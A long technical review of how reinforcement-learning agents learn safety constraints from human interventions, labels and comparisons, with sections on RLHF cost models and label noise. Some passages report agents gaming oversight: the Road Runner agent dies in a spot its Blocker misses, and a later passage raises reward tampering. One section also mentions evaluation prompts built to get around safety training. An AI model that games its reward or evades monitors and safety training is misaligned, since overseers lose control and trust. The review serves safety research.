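Labellers can judge danger only if they see examples of it, and a robot that drives well provides few. Recordings of past incidents help, as do harmless substitutes for real accidents. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention vehicles that stop gently against foam barriers and robots that drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

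Another approach is to let the agent attempt dangerous actions and block them. In human-intervention training, a person sees each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it would be catastrophic. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action. The system stores each state and action, labelled with the person's decision, and a classifier called the Blocker learns to predict these decisions. Once the Blocker does well on held-out examples, it replaces the person and keeps blocking for as long as the agent runs.

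Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human oversight on three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a person could keep up. One of the researchers watched every frame for about four and a half hours. In Pong, the agent was not to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was not to shoot its own barriers. In both games, the agent learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000. Agents that received penalties but could still carry out the actions never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers attribute this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about a mistake after avoiding it for a long time.

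The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, the rate fell to 0.0001 deaths per frame, 50 times lower than the 0.005 without oversight.

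Changing course at the last moment was enough to avoid all these catastrophes, so the watcher didn't need to be good at the game. Someone watching the corridor robot would have to intervene before the gap fell below the robot's stopping distance.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

> watching time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × catastrophic attempts needed

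In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and the agent tried to enter the forbidden zone once every 166 observations on average, so collecting 120 attempts took a little over four hours. Dangerous examples take more human time to collect as the agent's behaviour improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents of the time needed about 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimated that labelling would take at least a year.

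Later methods learn more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that assigns a negative reward when a person takes over, so the correction itself doesn't have to be good. Another also stores the corrections as demonstrations. Both still need a person to watch and decide when to step in. UniIntervene++ gives this job to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over if the second agent fails.

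### Judging hypothetical behaviour

Danger can also take place entirely inside a model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
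2. Use this environment model to generate hypothetical behaviour.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Fit a reward model, made up of several neural networks, to the labels. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with it.
5. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

In step 2, an optimiser looks for four kinds of behaviour. It seeks sequences on which the networks disagree, sequences unlike any that the person has labelled, and sequences with the highest or lowest predicted reward. High-reward sequences expose behaviour that the reward model overrates, and low-reward ones supply unsafe examples. For each kind, the optimiser solves

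> maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the sequence, J measures the property it is looking for, p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

ReQueST produces a reward and has no separate cost or budget. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the reward was 1 for a good step and −10 for an unsafe one. This fixed penalty has the drawbacks that Ray and colleagues describe. But the same hypothetical clips could provide labels for a cost function.

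In that task, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start next to it. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only for states that an agent had visited. They learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. This is a favourable test, because the researchers wrote the environment model by hand and a program with access to the true answers supplied the labels. When the agent started from its training position, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. In the study's car-racing game, which used a learned environment model, leaving out the low-reward sequences harmed the results most, because ordinary driving contains few unsafe states.

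Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated labeller with real people and moved to a 3D arena, where the agent collected apples and had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Scoring the hypothetical clips took 10 hours. Contractors drew a curve over each 50-frame clip to show how well the agent was doing, which took about 90 seconds, rather than choosing among the three original labels. With those labels, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, partly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating one.

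The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent collected all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors as they explored. When the researchers repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the agent was about as safe. This suggests that the environment model can be trained without recordings of real accidents, at least when people can approach the danger and turn back.

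Rahtz and colleagues set out three conditions for learning constraints from labelled states. First, people must be able to recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. That is reasonable for a cliff edge, but a future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways that nobody notices. Second, there must be near-unsafe states to label. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor has almost none, because it is safe until it opens its gripper. Third, the method needs many recordings of safe exploration, which may be hard to get if only a few experts can do the task.

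Errors in the environment model can make the learned boundary wrong even when the labels are correct. If the corridor robot's recordings contain no hard braking on a wet floor, the model may generate clips in which the robot always stops from 2 m/s within 0.34 m. Labellers would correctly call those clips safe, and the learned boundary could then make the same mistake as a formula written for a dry floor, classifying unsafe states as safe.

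Kazantzidis and colleagues have since replaced the slowest part of ReQueST, the optimiser that generates clips. On their computer, it took over three minutes to generate each 50-step clip, so the 75 clips used for the best ReQueST model took about four hours. Instead, they had a person drive inside the learned simulator, exploring freely and going off the road on purpose. Ten games of about 30 seconds each provided enough material. The clips were more varied, and there was weak evidence that the car drove better, but with the same three labels it left the road about as often as before. Asking whether each clip was safe did improve safety.

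The simulator still had to learn what leaving the road looks like, so it was trained on 600 recorded games, including some in which the researchers deliberately drove unsafely. Where a real failure would be catastrophic, as with a car near a cliff, the researchers propose recording the car close to the edge and labelling those states as unsafe.

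## Turning labels into a cost function and training on it

If every state has its own label, fitting a cost function is an ordinary classification problem. The designer trains a classifier, usually a small neural network, to estimate the probability p that a state is safe. Training adjusts the network to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over all the labels:

> loss = −log p, for a state labelled safe
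>
> loss = −log(1 − p), for a state labelled unsafe

Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If the corridor robot's classifier gives a dangerous state a 60% chance of being safe, the loss is 0.92, and at 99% it is 4.6.

A cut-off then turns the probability into a cost for constrained training, for example 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Even a low rate of classification errors can push the measured cost far over the budget. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless states that the robot passes through. Over 500 decisions, that adds 5 to the cost of each delivery, ten times the budget of 0.5, even if the robot never does anything dangerous. The Lagrange multiplier then rises until the robot avoids the flagged states, however much that slows its deliveries.

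As the policy changes, the robot also reaches situations that nobody has labelled, so many methods alternate between recording, labelling, refitting the classifier and updating the policy. This loop corrects false safes better than false unsafes. If a false safe allows quicker deliveries, the robot learns to go there, so the mistake soon appears in new recordings and a labeller can correct it. The robot learns to avoid a false unsafe, so no new recording shows the mistake. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the labels from about the last two rounds, their agents became too cautious. They suggest two reasons: false unsafes go uncorrected, and the classifier forgets what it learned from older labels.

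### From segment labels to state costs

Chirra and colleagues designed their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), for labels that cover a whole segment. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe. If the network estimates a probability p for each state and action, the probability that a segment of k steps is safe is therefore a product:

> p(segment) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

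Putting this product into the cross-entropy loss, the natural approach, works badly on long segments because the product shrinks towards zero. Even if the network gives each step a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is only 0.7%. The loss for a segment labelled unsafe, −log(1 − p(segment)), is then already close to zero, so the label has almost no effect on the network. If the network becomes nearly certain that every step is safe, the same loss becomes very large. When the researchers tried this, the training signal either vanished or exploded.

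Their solution is a *surrogate loss*, an easier loss that stands in for the original. For an unsafe segment, it replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that all of them are:

> 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k becomes (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

The logarithm of the new product is a sum with one term per step, so each step's training signal doesn't depend on the other steps. In practice, the designer gives every state its segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier. The probability that all steps are unsafe cannot exceed the probability that at least one is, so the surrogate loss is never smaller than the original loss, and making the surrogate small keeps the original small too.

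This treats many harmless states as unsafe, but other segments can outvote the wrong labels. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is

> p(safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when this falls below one half.

Suppose the corridor robot's starting position appears in 100 labelled segments. In 70 of them, the robot later drives too close to someone. The starting position is harmless, but it scores 30/100 = 0.3, so the learned cost forbids it.

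How often a harmless state appears in an unsafe segment depends on the segment's length. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the other steps in a harmless state's segment of k steps are all safe with probability 0.99^(k − 1). That is 83% for segments of 20 steps and 50% for segments of 70. With segments longer than about 70 steps, a typical harmless state appears mostly in unsafe segments, and the learned cost function classifies it as unsafe.

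Real violations tend to come in runs, so segments can be longer. If the same 1% came in runs of ten steps, segments could be nearly ten times as long before typical harmless states were forbidden. The problem also shrinks as the agent becomes safer, provided it still visits the wrongly flagged states.

The errors go in only one direction. A dangerous state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so it never appears in a safe one and always scores 0. Only harmless states can get the wrong cost. For any policy, Chirra and colleagues show that

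> learned cost − true cost = expected visits to harmless states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones

This difference cannot be negative, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost.

The proof requires correct labels and a dataset that includes every state. If the labeller misses the danger in more than half of the segments that contain a dangerous state, that state is wrongly classified as safe. A state that never appears in the data has no score, so the network can only extrapolate from other states. A real network also fits the scores only approximately, so the guarantee applies to an ideal version of the method.

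Since the learned cost tends to be too high, the researchers also tried raising the budget to compensate. On a task where a simulated car must circle without leaving a marked area, larger increases gave better results. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

### RLSF against known costs

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks and compared it with PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, trained on the true cost. The budget was zero in seven tasks and 35 or 40 in the other four. The table shows six of the tasks, with the result for the true cost before each arrow and the result for the learned cost after it.

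| Task | What each label covers | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle: circle between two boundaries | Whole episode | 45.3 → 36.4 | 0.4% → 1.9% of steps |
| HalfCheetah: run below a speed limit | Whole episode | 2,787 → 2,113 | 0.42% → 0.06% of steps |
| Walker2d: walk below a speed limit | Whole episode | 2,947 → 2,783 | 0.16% → 0.05% of steps |
| Point Goal: reach goals among obstacles | One step | 26.2 → 24.7 | 34.2 → 35.1, budget 40 |
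| Car Goal: the same with a car | One step | 27.4 → 24.3 | 41.7 → 41.3, budget 40 |
| Point Push: push a block among obstacles | One step | 6.0 → 2.7 | 26.1 → 30.5, budget 35 |

On 7 of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% as much reward as the agent trained with the known cost function. The real gap may be smaller, because that agent's results come from its best run, while RLSF's are averages over six runs.

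The test was easy in that a script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so they contained no mistakes. The experiment shows that the method can recover a cost function from correct labels, and the researchers call for tests with people.

The results for the Goal and Push tasks also come from single-step segments, so they aren't evidence about long ones. An agent in these tasks touches small obstacles only briefly, so it is hard to tell from a label for a whole episode which step was dangerous. When the researchers tried longer segments on Point Goal, the learned cost was much too high and the agent did far worse. They also used single steps in three driving scenarios, where a new agent drove so badly that a labeller would have had to label every long segment unsafe.

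Single-step labels would take people a very long time to provide. For Point Goal, the script labelled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each. A person would need about 3,600 hours to do the same at 1.66 seconds per state, the average in the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues. The tasks with whole-episode labels needed about 650 to 4,200 answers, which is much more realistic for people to provide.

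### Choosing which episodes to label

RLSF saves labels by showing the labeller only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. The program that selects them works as follows:

1. Convert each state into a short code of +1s and −1s by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix and keeping only the signs. Similar states tend to get the same code.
2. Count a state as novel if its code has never appeared in a labelled episode.
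3. Request labels for an episode if it contains at least a set number of novel states.

The number of queries falls as the agent's behaviour settles, so nobody has to plan a schedule. In one comparison, the novelty method gave the best results with about 1,950 queries. The alternatives each had 2,000 queries, spread evenly or concentrated early in training, and chose episodes either at random or by how uncertain the classifier was. The novelty method relies on the classifier being less accurate on novel episodes, which Chirra and colleagues confirmed.

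However, the codes depend only on the direction of the vector of numbers that describes a state, not its length, so they can hide important differences. If the corridor robot's state consisted only of speed and gap, 1 m/s at 0.4 m and 2 m/s at 0.8 m would always share a code, because the second pair is double the first. On a wet floor, the robot can stop in time in the first case but not in the second. If the program had seen only the harmless state, it would treat the dangerous one as familiar. Appending a constant, such as 1, to each vector makes their directions differ.

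### Learning the budget as well

RLSF learns the cost but requires a known budget. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) assume both are unknown. Their labeller gives one label to a whole episode or part of one, and "safe" means the total cost so far is within the budget. An episode with a few minor violations can therefore still be labelled safe.

The obvious model learns a cost c for each step and a budget b, and predicts

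> P(safe) = σ(b − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. But many combinations of cost and budget make the same predictions. For episodes of 500 steps, adding 0.05 to the cost of every step and 25 to the budget changes nothing.

TraCeS, the method that Low and Kumar prefer, avoids separate costs and budgets. It estimates the probability that the episode is still safe after each step and defines the step's *credit* as the ratio of the new probability to the previous one:

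> credit at step t = P(safe up to step t) / P(safe up to step t − 1)

The product of all the credits is the probability that the whole episode is safe. Each credit is at most 1 because later good behaviour cannot undo an earlier violation.

Suppose the corridor robot's delivery has a 96% chance of being safe before a near miss and a 72% chance after it. The credit for that step is the ratio of the two, 0.75. To use this in ordinary constrained training, TraCeS takes −log(credit) as the cost, which is 0.29 here. Steps that change nothing have a credit of 1 and a cost of 0. If the designer wants 90% of episodes to be safe, the budget is −log 0.9, or 0.105, so the near miss alone uses almost three times the average allowance.

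The same action can have a different cost later in an episode, when less of the true budget remains. The network therefore keeps a running summary of the episode, and the policy receives that summary along with the current state.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with a true budget of 25. It kept the average cost within the budget on all of them, while the simpler model with an explicit cost and budget went far over on some, with an average cost of 284 on one. Even PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which was given the true costs, exceeded the budget on five tasks. RLSF, which was given the budget, was run on eight of the tasks. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of these and used fewer labelled trajectories on six, but on Walker2d it earned 2,211 to RLSF's 2,798.

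A script again provided the labels. The researchers first trained both methods' cost models on an existing dataset. The 12 tasks include circling and running, but not the Goal or Push tasks, for which RLSF had to switch to single-step labels.

The learned costs were highest around the moment when the true total cost reached 25, and most of the cost was assigned to the steps just after it. This makes sense because the label changes from safe to unsafe there. But a designer who used these costs to find dangerous states could overlook the earlier violations.

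### Learning constraints from comparisons

People can also compare two episodes and choose the safer one. The standard way to fit a cost to such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which bases the probability of each answer on the difference between two total costs:

> P(episode 1 is safer) = σ(C₂ − C₁)

Comparisons between episodes can't determine where the limit lies on their own. Li, Ruan and Geng therefore also collect a safe or unsafe label for each episode in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). They treat this label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that exactly meets the budget, and fix that episode's learned cost at 0. Safe episodes should then have negative learned costs and unsafe ones positive learned costs.

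A model can get every comparison and label right and still misjudge the constraint, because comparisons show that one delivery is worse than another but not by how much. Suppose nine corridor deliveries have a true cost of 0 and one has a cost of 50. Their average of 5 exceeds the budget of 2. If the model gives the nine safe deliveries −0.1 each and the unsafe one 0.5, it ranks and classifies them all correctly, but their average is −0.04, which satisfies the learned limit of 0.

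Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because one accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs. Their method, PbCRL, requires unsafe episodes to score above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. In the example, a δ of 1 might raise the unsafe delivery's score from 0.5 to 1.5, which would bring the average to 0.06, correctly above the limit.

The paper's proof shows that this change raises the learned costs of unsafe episodes, but not that they rise by the right amount, which depends on δ. On the Goal task, with a budget of 20, the trained agent's true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. PbCRL adjusts δ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share that labellers report. It also rewards the cost model for giving varied scores, since nearly identical scores give the policy little guidance.

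With budgets chosen for each task, PbCRL came close to an agent that was given the true cost. On Goal, PbCRL had a reward of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5, compared with 23.5 and 20.7 for that agent. The same setup with a standard Bradley–Terry model had a slightly higher reward but exceeded the budget, with a cost of 27.0.

A script answered up to 20,000 queries for each method. PbCRL used 18,000 of its queries on recordings of an agent trained with the true costs. Nobody would have such an agent if the constraint were unknown, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with less suitable recordings.

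### A uniform budget and the Goal task

Li and colleagues also repeated their six robot tasks with a budget of 20 for each, instead of budgets from 5 to 40. Results worsened most on the two hardest tasks.

| Task and method | Reward with the original budget | Reward with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Push (originally 35), known cost | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Push, PbCRL | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Button (originally 40), known cost | 9.0 | 2.6 |
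| Button, PbCRL | 8.7 | 1.8 |

Since the agent with the true cost also lost most of its reward, the tight budget must have caused much of the drop. The paper uses this result to defend setting budgets by task difficulty, so that differences between methods remain visible.

In a real application, changing the budget would be harder with PbCRL than with RLSF. With RLSF, the designer can change the budget and retrain the policy. In PbCRL, the safe and unsafe labels already depend on the budget, so some episodes would need new labels.

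The two papers report very different results for RLSF on the Goal task.

| RLSF on Goal | Chirra and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 40 | 20 |
| Labels | One per step, in about 7,900 episodes | At most 20,000 queries, apparently for whole episodes |
| Reward | 24.7 | 5.8 |
| True cost | 35.1 | 8.2 |
| Learned cost | Close to the true cost | 89.5 |

The lower budget cannot explain the difference. The agent with known costs still earned 23.5 with a budget of 20, and a learned cost of 89.5 would have exceeded a budget of 40 as well. The agent in the newer test was much safer than the budget required, but the learned cost overcounted unsafe steps by about 81 per 1,000-step episode. Because the learned cost is so far above the budget, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy.

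The labels are the more likely cause. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to using whole episodes as segments, which had already failed on this task in the original RLSF experiments. RLSF also labels a segment "unsafe" if it contains any unsafe step, which works poorly for whole episodes when the budget is positive. An agent that averages 20 unsafe steps per episode will have at least one in almost every episode, so nearly all the labels will be "unsafe". TraCeS and PbCRL instead label an episode by whether it exceeded its budget, which gives a more useful mix of labels.

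The newer test is therefore good evidence that RLSF should not learn from whole-episode labels on tasks like Goal. It doesn't show that PbCRL would do better if both had a label for every step. Still, few projects would have the resources to label every step, and PbCRL did well without such labels.

### Using weaker labels

Some projects have only a collection of known bad examples. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of recordings of drivers running red lights. It trains a cost model to assign higher costs to the bad examples than to a larger set of ordinary recordings. Some of these rankings are wrong because the ordinary recordings can also include dangerous driving, but the bad examples are worse on average, and the errors did not noticeably harm the results.

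*SafeMIL* (2025) compares groups of recordings. When it uses short clips to save computation, it has the same problem as RLSF, because a clip from a bad recording may contain only good behaviour. If the groups are large enough, the bad ones should still have a higher average cost.

Haroon and Fleming (2026) explain in *Certified Safety Curation* why costs for single steps remain unreliable in such methods. A comparison of two clips depends only on their total costs, so if the corridor robot always brakes hard one step after coming too close to someone, the model can put the cost on either step without changing any prediction. When the researchers trained networks from different random starting points, the networks' safety scores for whole episodes agreed well, but the 1% of steps that each network scored highest overlapped by as little as 39%.

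Their method therefore averages the scores over each recorded episode instead of using the step scores individually. It then selects the safest episodes and trains a policy to imitate them. It uses a further 200 labels, each marking whether an episode exceeded its budget, to set how strict the selection must be. The method certifies a selection only if the procedure has at most a 10% chance of approving one in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe.

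The resulting policies met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method could certify the selected recordings on only four. The certificate covers only the recordings, and a policy trained to imitate them can still behave differently. But for a designer who already has many safe recordings, this is an easy way to avoid working out how much each step contributed to a violation.

### Learned costs for language models

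For a language model, a person can judge a complete response as a single action, so nobody has to work out which step made an episode unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constrained training to this case. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Safe RLHF* collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness, plus a safe or unsafe label for each response. It trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons and labels. The cost model was meant to give safe responses negative scores and unsafe ones positive scores. A Lagrangian method then maximised average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit.

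Several later methods keep the separate reward and cost models but use them differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the language model under a deliberately strict version of the constraint, then tests its safety separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates a response.

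Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the harmfulness comparisons with 2,500 pairs of prompts and responses that people labelled as safe or unsafe. The set included harmless responses, some with alarming words such as "ethical hacking", and harmful responses to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Any response that could help someone cause harm counted as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. They fine-tuned a language model on these labels with cross-entropy loss to estimate the probability that a response is unsafe, and used this probability as the cost.

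The researchers argue that comparisons can push a safe response over the limit. Five safe responses have only five labels, but ranking them gives ten comparisons, which require some responses to have higher costs than others. A model can satisfy both the labels and the comparisons by ranking all five responses while keeping every cost below zero. A safe response can still end up over the limit if training stops before the model finds such costs, or if something restricts how far apart they can be.

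Pandit and colleagues compared the cost models by running both on 1,000 responses from a language model trained with the 2023 method. Human experts then checked the responses.

| Cost model | Responses it classified as safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: comparisons and labels | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| 2025: labels only | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older model rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. The researchers attribute this partly to how it reacted to particular words, and it did reject a refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical". The newer model made far fewer such mistakes but accepted nine times as many harmful responses. About 9% of the responses each model accepted were harmful, so the newer one is more useful without being stricter.

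The researchers also trained a language model with the new cost and a fixed penalty in place of the Lagrange multiplier. On 120 unseen prompts designed to get around safety training, 106 of its responses counted as safe, compared with 22 for the 2023 method. However, the researchers scored these responses with the new cost model, which they had also used to train the language model. The advantage was smaller when people compared the responses. On 1,172 prompts, they judged the new model's response less harmful in 677 cases and the older model's in 455, with 40 ties. Since both the labels and the penalty had changed, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

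## Wrong labels

Most of the experiments in the previous section used a script that always gave the correct label. People make mistakes, even when a recording shows everything they need to know. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) puts the share of wrong labels in classification datasets at 8% to 38.5%.

Correct labels can also conflict when one label covers a whole segment or the state leaves out something important. To separate those cases from labelling mistakes, we assume for now that every corridor floor is wet and that the labellers know it. At 2 m/s, the correct boundary is then a gap of 1.02 m.

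### How each kind of error moves the boundary

| Error | Example at 2 m/s | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The labeller sometimes presses the wrong key | Stays at 1.02 m if there are enough labels and slips are equally common in both directions |
| One-sided caution | The labeller calls everything within 1.5 m unsafe | 1.5 m, which creates false unsafes |
| Late reaction | The labeller presses the button half a second late | 0.02 m, which makes almost every dangerous state a false safe |
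| Errors near the boundary | The labeller can't tell 0.9 m from 1.1 m | Anywhere between the two, depending on which states happened to get which label |
| Different standards | Three labellers require 1.1, 1.3 and 2 m | 1.3 m, the middle standard |

The last row follows from the cut-off. The share of "unsafe" labels at any gap is the share of labellers who require a larger gap, and it crosses one half at the middle labeller's standard. If someone who requires only 1 m replaces the strictest of the three, the boundary moves to 1.1 m, although the robot and the floor have not changed.

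Correct labels on similar states can outweigh scattered labelling errors, but not errors concentrated in one region of the state space. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows mathematically that the error in a classifier's estimate depends on where the wrong labels are as well as how many there are.

### When a cut-off of one half survives

Let a be the rate at which labellers call an unsafe state safe, and b the rate at which they call a safe state unsafe. If these rates are the same everywhere, then

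> observed unsafe rate = (1 − a − b) × true unsafe rate + b

If a is the share of unsafe states labelled safe and b is the share of safe states labelled unsafe, the observed rate of unsafe labels is (1 − a) × true + b × (1 − true), where "true" is the actual rate of unsafe states. Novello and Tonello prove that a classifier trained on the wrong labels learns this observed rate if a + b is below 1. When a + b = 1, the observed rate is b everywhere, so the labels contain no information about which states are unsafe.

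A certainly dangerous state is labelled dangerous at a rate of 1 − a, and a certainly safe state at a rate of b. With enough labels for every state, a cut-off of one half therefore classifies both correctly as long as a and b are each below 50%.

A real classifier has too few labels for that, so it averages over similar states, and near the boundary it averages over a mixture of safe and dangerous ones. There the two rates have to be equal. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) proves that the cut-off stays correct for equal rates below 50%. With unequal rates, the classifier calls a mixture unsafe only when

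> true unsafe rate > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the corridor robot's labellers miss 40% of dangerous states and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the right-hand side is 82%. If the classifier also blurs gaps over a 20 cm range, so that the true rate seems to fall steadily from 100% at 0.92 m to zero at 1.12 m, the learned boundary moves from 1.02 m to 0.96 m. A robot that starts braking at 0.96 m hits the person at about 0.5 m/s. If labellers miss more than half of dangerous states, the classifier permits the whole dangerous region.

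The fix is to move the cut-off, as *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) also points out. The correct value is (1 − a + b)/2, or 0.325 in this example. The designer needs to know both rates to calculate it, which usually means checking a sample of the labels against something more reliable.

### Rare dangers

Equal error rates do not change the cut-off, but they can still ruin a dataset in which unsafe states are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 states are unsafe and that labellers flip 5% of all labels at random.

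| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe states | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 16% of the states labelled unsafe are dangerous. The other 495 are false alarms, which slow the robot down if the classifier learns them. But the 5 dangerous states labelled safe matter most once training starts.

The wrongly permitted states make up 0.05% of the permitted states, so a robot that picked permitted states at random would hardly ever enter one. But training searches for the permitted behaviour with the highest reward, and driving fast close to people saves time, so training steers the robot towards these states. If the trained robot passes through one of them on every delivery, its learned cost is 0 and its true cost is 1, twice the budget of 0.5.

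The five wrong "safe" labels do the most harm where the robot has few recordings, because elsewhere correct labels from neighbouring states may outweigh them. To find them, someone has to check safe labels, preferably for the states that the trained policy visits most in simulation. Checking only the 590 unsafe labels again would take less work, but it would correct only the safe states labelled unsafe.

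A single wrong label is enough to invalidate some guarantees. The algorithm of Bennett and colleagues discards every candidate boundary that contradicts any label, so one wrong label eliminates the true boundary. Their proof that the agent never acts unsafely assumes that this cannot happen.

### Late stops

When people label by stopping the robot or taking over, a late reaction puts the label at the wrong moment. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervising simulated cars intervened late for several reasons. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek also expect people to react later as they come to trust the policy, which would make the labels less accurate as the policy improves.

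An earlier method labels the states just before a takeover as bad and states without a takeover as good. When a takeover comes late, the car was already going wrong in many of the states labelled good. On a simulated highway, a car trained this way drove the fastest and crashed or left the road in every test.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "too late to prevent the crash". They then compare stretches of driving, treating one where a supervisor took over as worse than one that an equally or less tolerant supervisor let pass. On the highway, the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road fell to 34% with the supervisor's answers and to 58% with a rough guess in their place. The gap was much smaller at a roundabout (30% against 24%) and an intersection (44% against 40%).

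*DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that feedback could make an agent learn worse if the agent treated late judgements as immediate. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early remedy, TAMER, which spreads each judgement over the preceding steps according to how likely each delay is. However, even a perfect estimate of the delay may not identify a single bad state. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real takeovers and found that people stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, in states that individually looked hardly worse than the others.

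Missing a stop can do less damage than stopping late. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a simulated supervisor stops a lunar lander when it makes a poor move, and the lander learns from a penalty of 1 per stop. If the supervisor misses a share p of the stops at random, the average penalty for a poor move falls to 1 − p, but poor moves are still penalised more than good ones. A method that stays close to an existing policy landed successfully 99% of the time even when the supervisor missed 80% of the stops. False stops are worse than missed ones because they end the episode, so nothing that would have come later is recorded.

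The apparent conflict with the rare-danger example arises because each state there had one permanent label, while the lander receives a new judgement every time it repeats the mistake. The result therefore depends on the supervisor's errors being independent from one visit to the next. The result also covers only landings after training, and on a real machine each missed stop during training could be an accident.

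The same study shows how much a starting policy helps when stops are delayed. Without one, the success rate fell from 62% with immediate stops to 1% with stops 32 steps late. The method that stays close to an existing policy kept a 99% success rate, but it gained almost nothing from a starting policy that had only learned to avoid stops.

Instructions and hindsight can also shift the point at which annotators mark the start of danger. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a collection of clips for testing video safety monitors, told annotators to mark the start of a risk later rather than earlier when in doubt. The stated reason was that marking it too early would count reasonable warnings against the monitors. But a cost function fitted to such labels could permit the first moments of danger. Hindsight can push the mark earlier by making a situation seem riskier. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver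 Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people rated the riskiness of driving clips at 4.01 on average when the clips stopped just before a minor accident, and at 4.61 after they had seen the accident.

### How often people agree

Nobody knows the true error rates of most labellers, but researchers can measure how often two people give the same answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, showed three people 820 five-second windows, mostly from dashcam videos, and asked whether a warning was due at the last frame. Any two of them agreed 81.9% of the time. They called for a warning in 25% of answers one second before the moment that the dataset marks as the start of the hazard, 56% half a second after it, and 84% half a second before the accident. Their answers were therefore most evenly split close to the boundary that a classifier would have to learn.

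Agreement is much higher when people can see how a clip ends. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu et al., 2026) compared crowd workers with trained annotators on videos of crashes, arson, protests and ship collisions. The two groups agreed on every risk label in the sample, and their timings differed by less than four frames on average.

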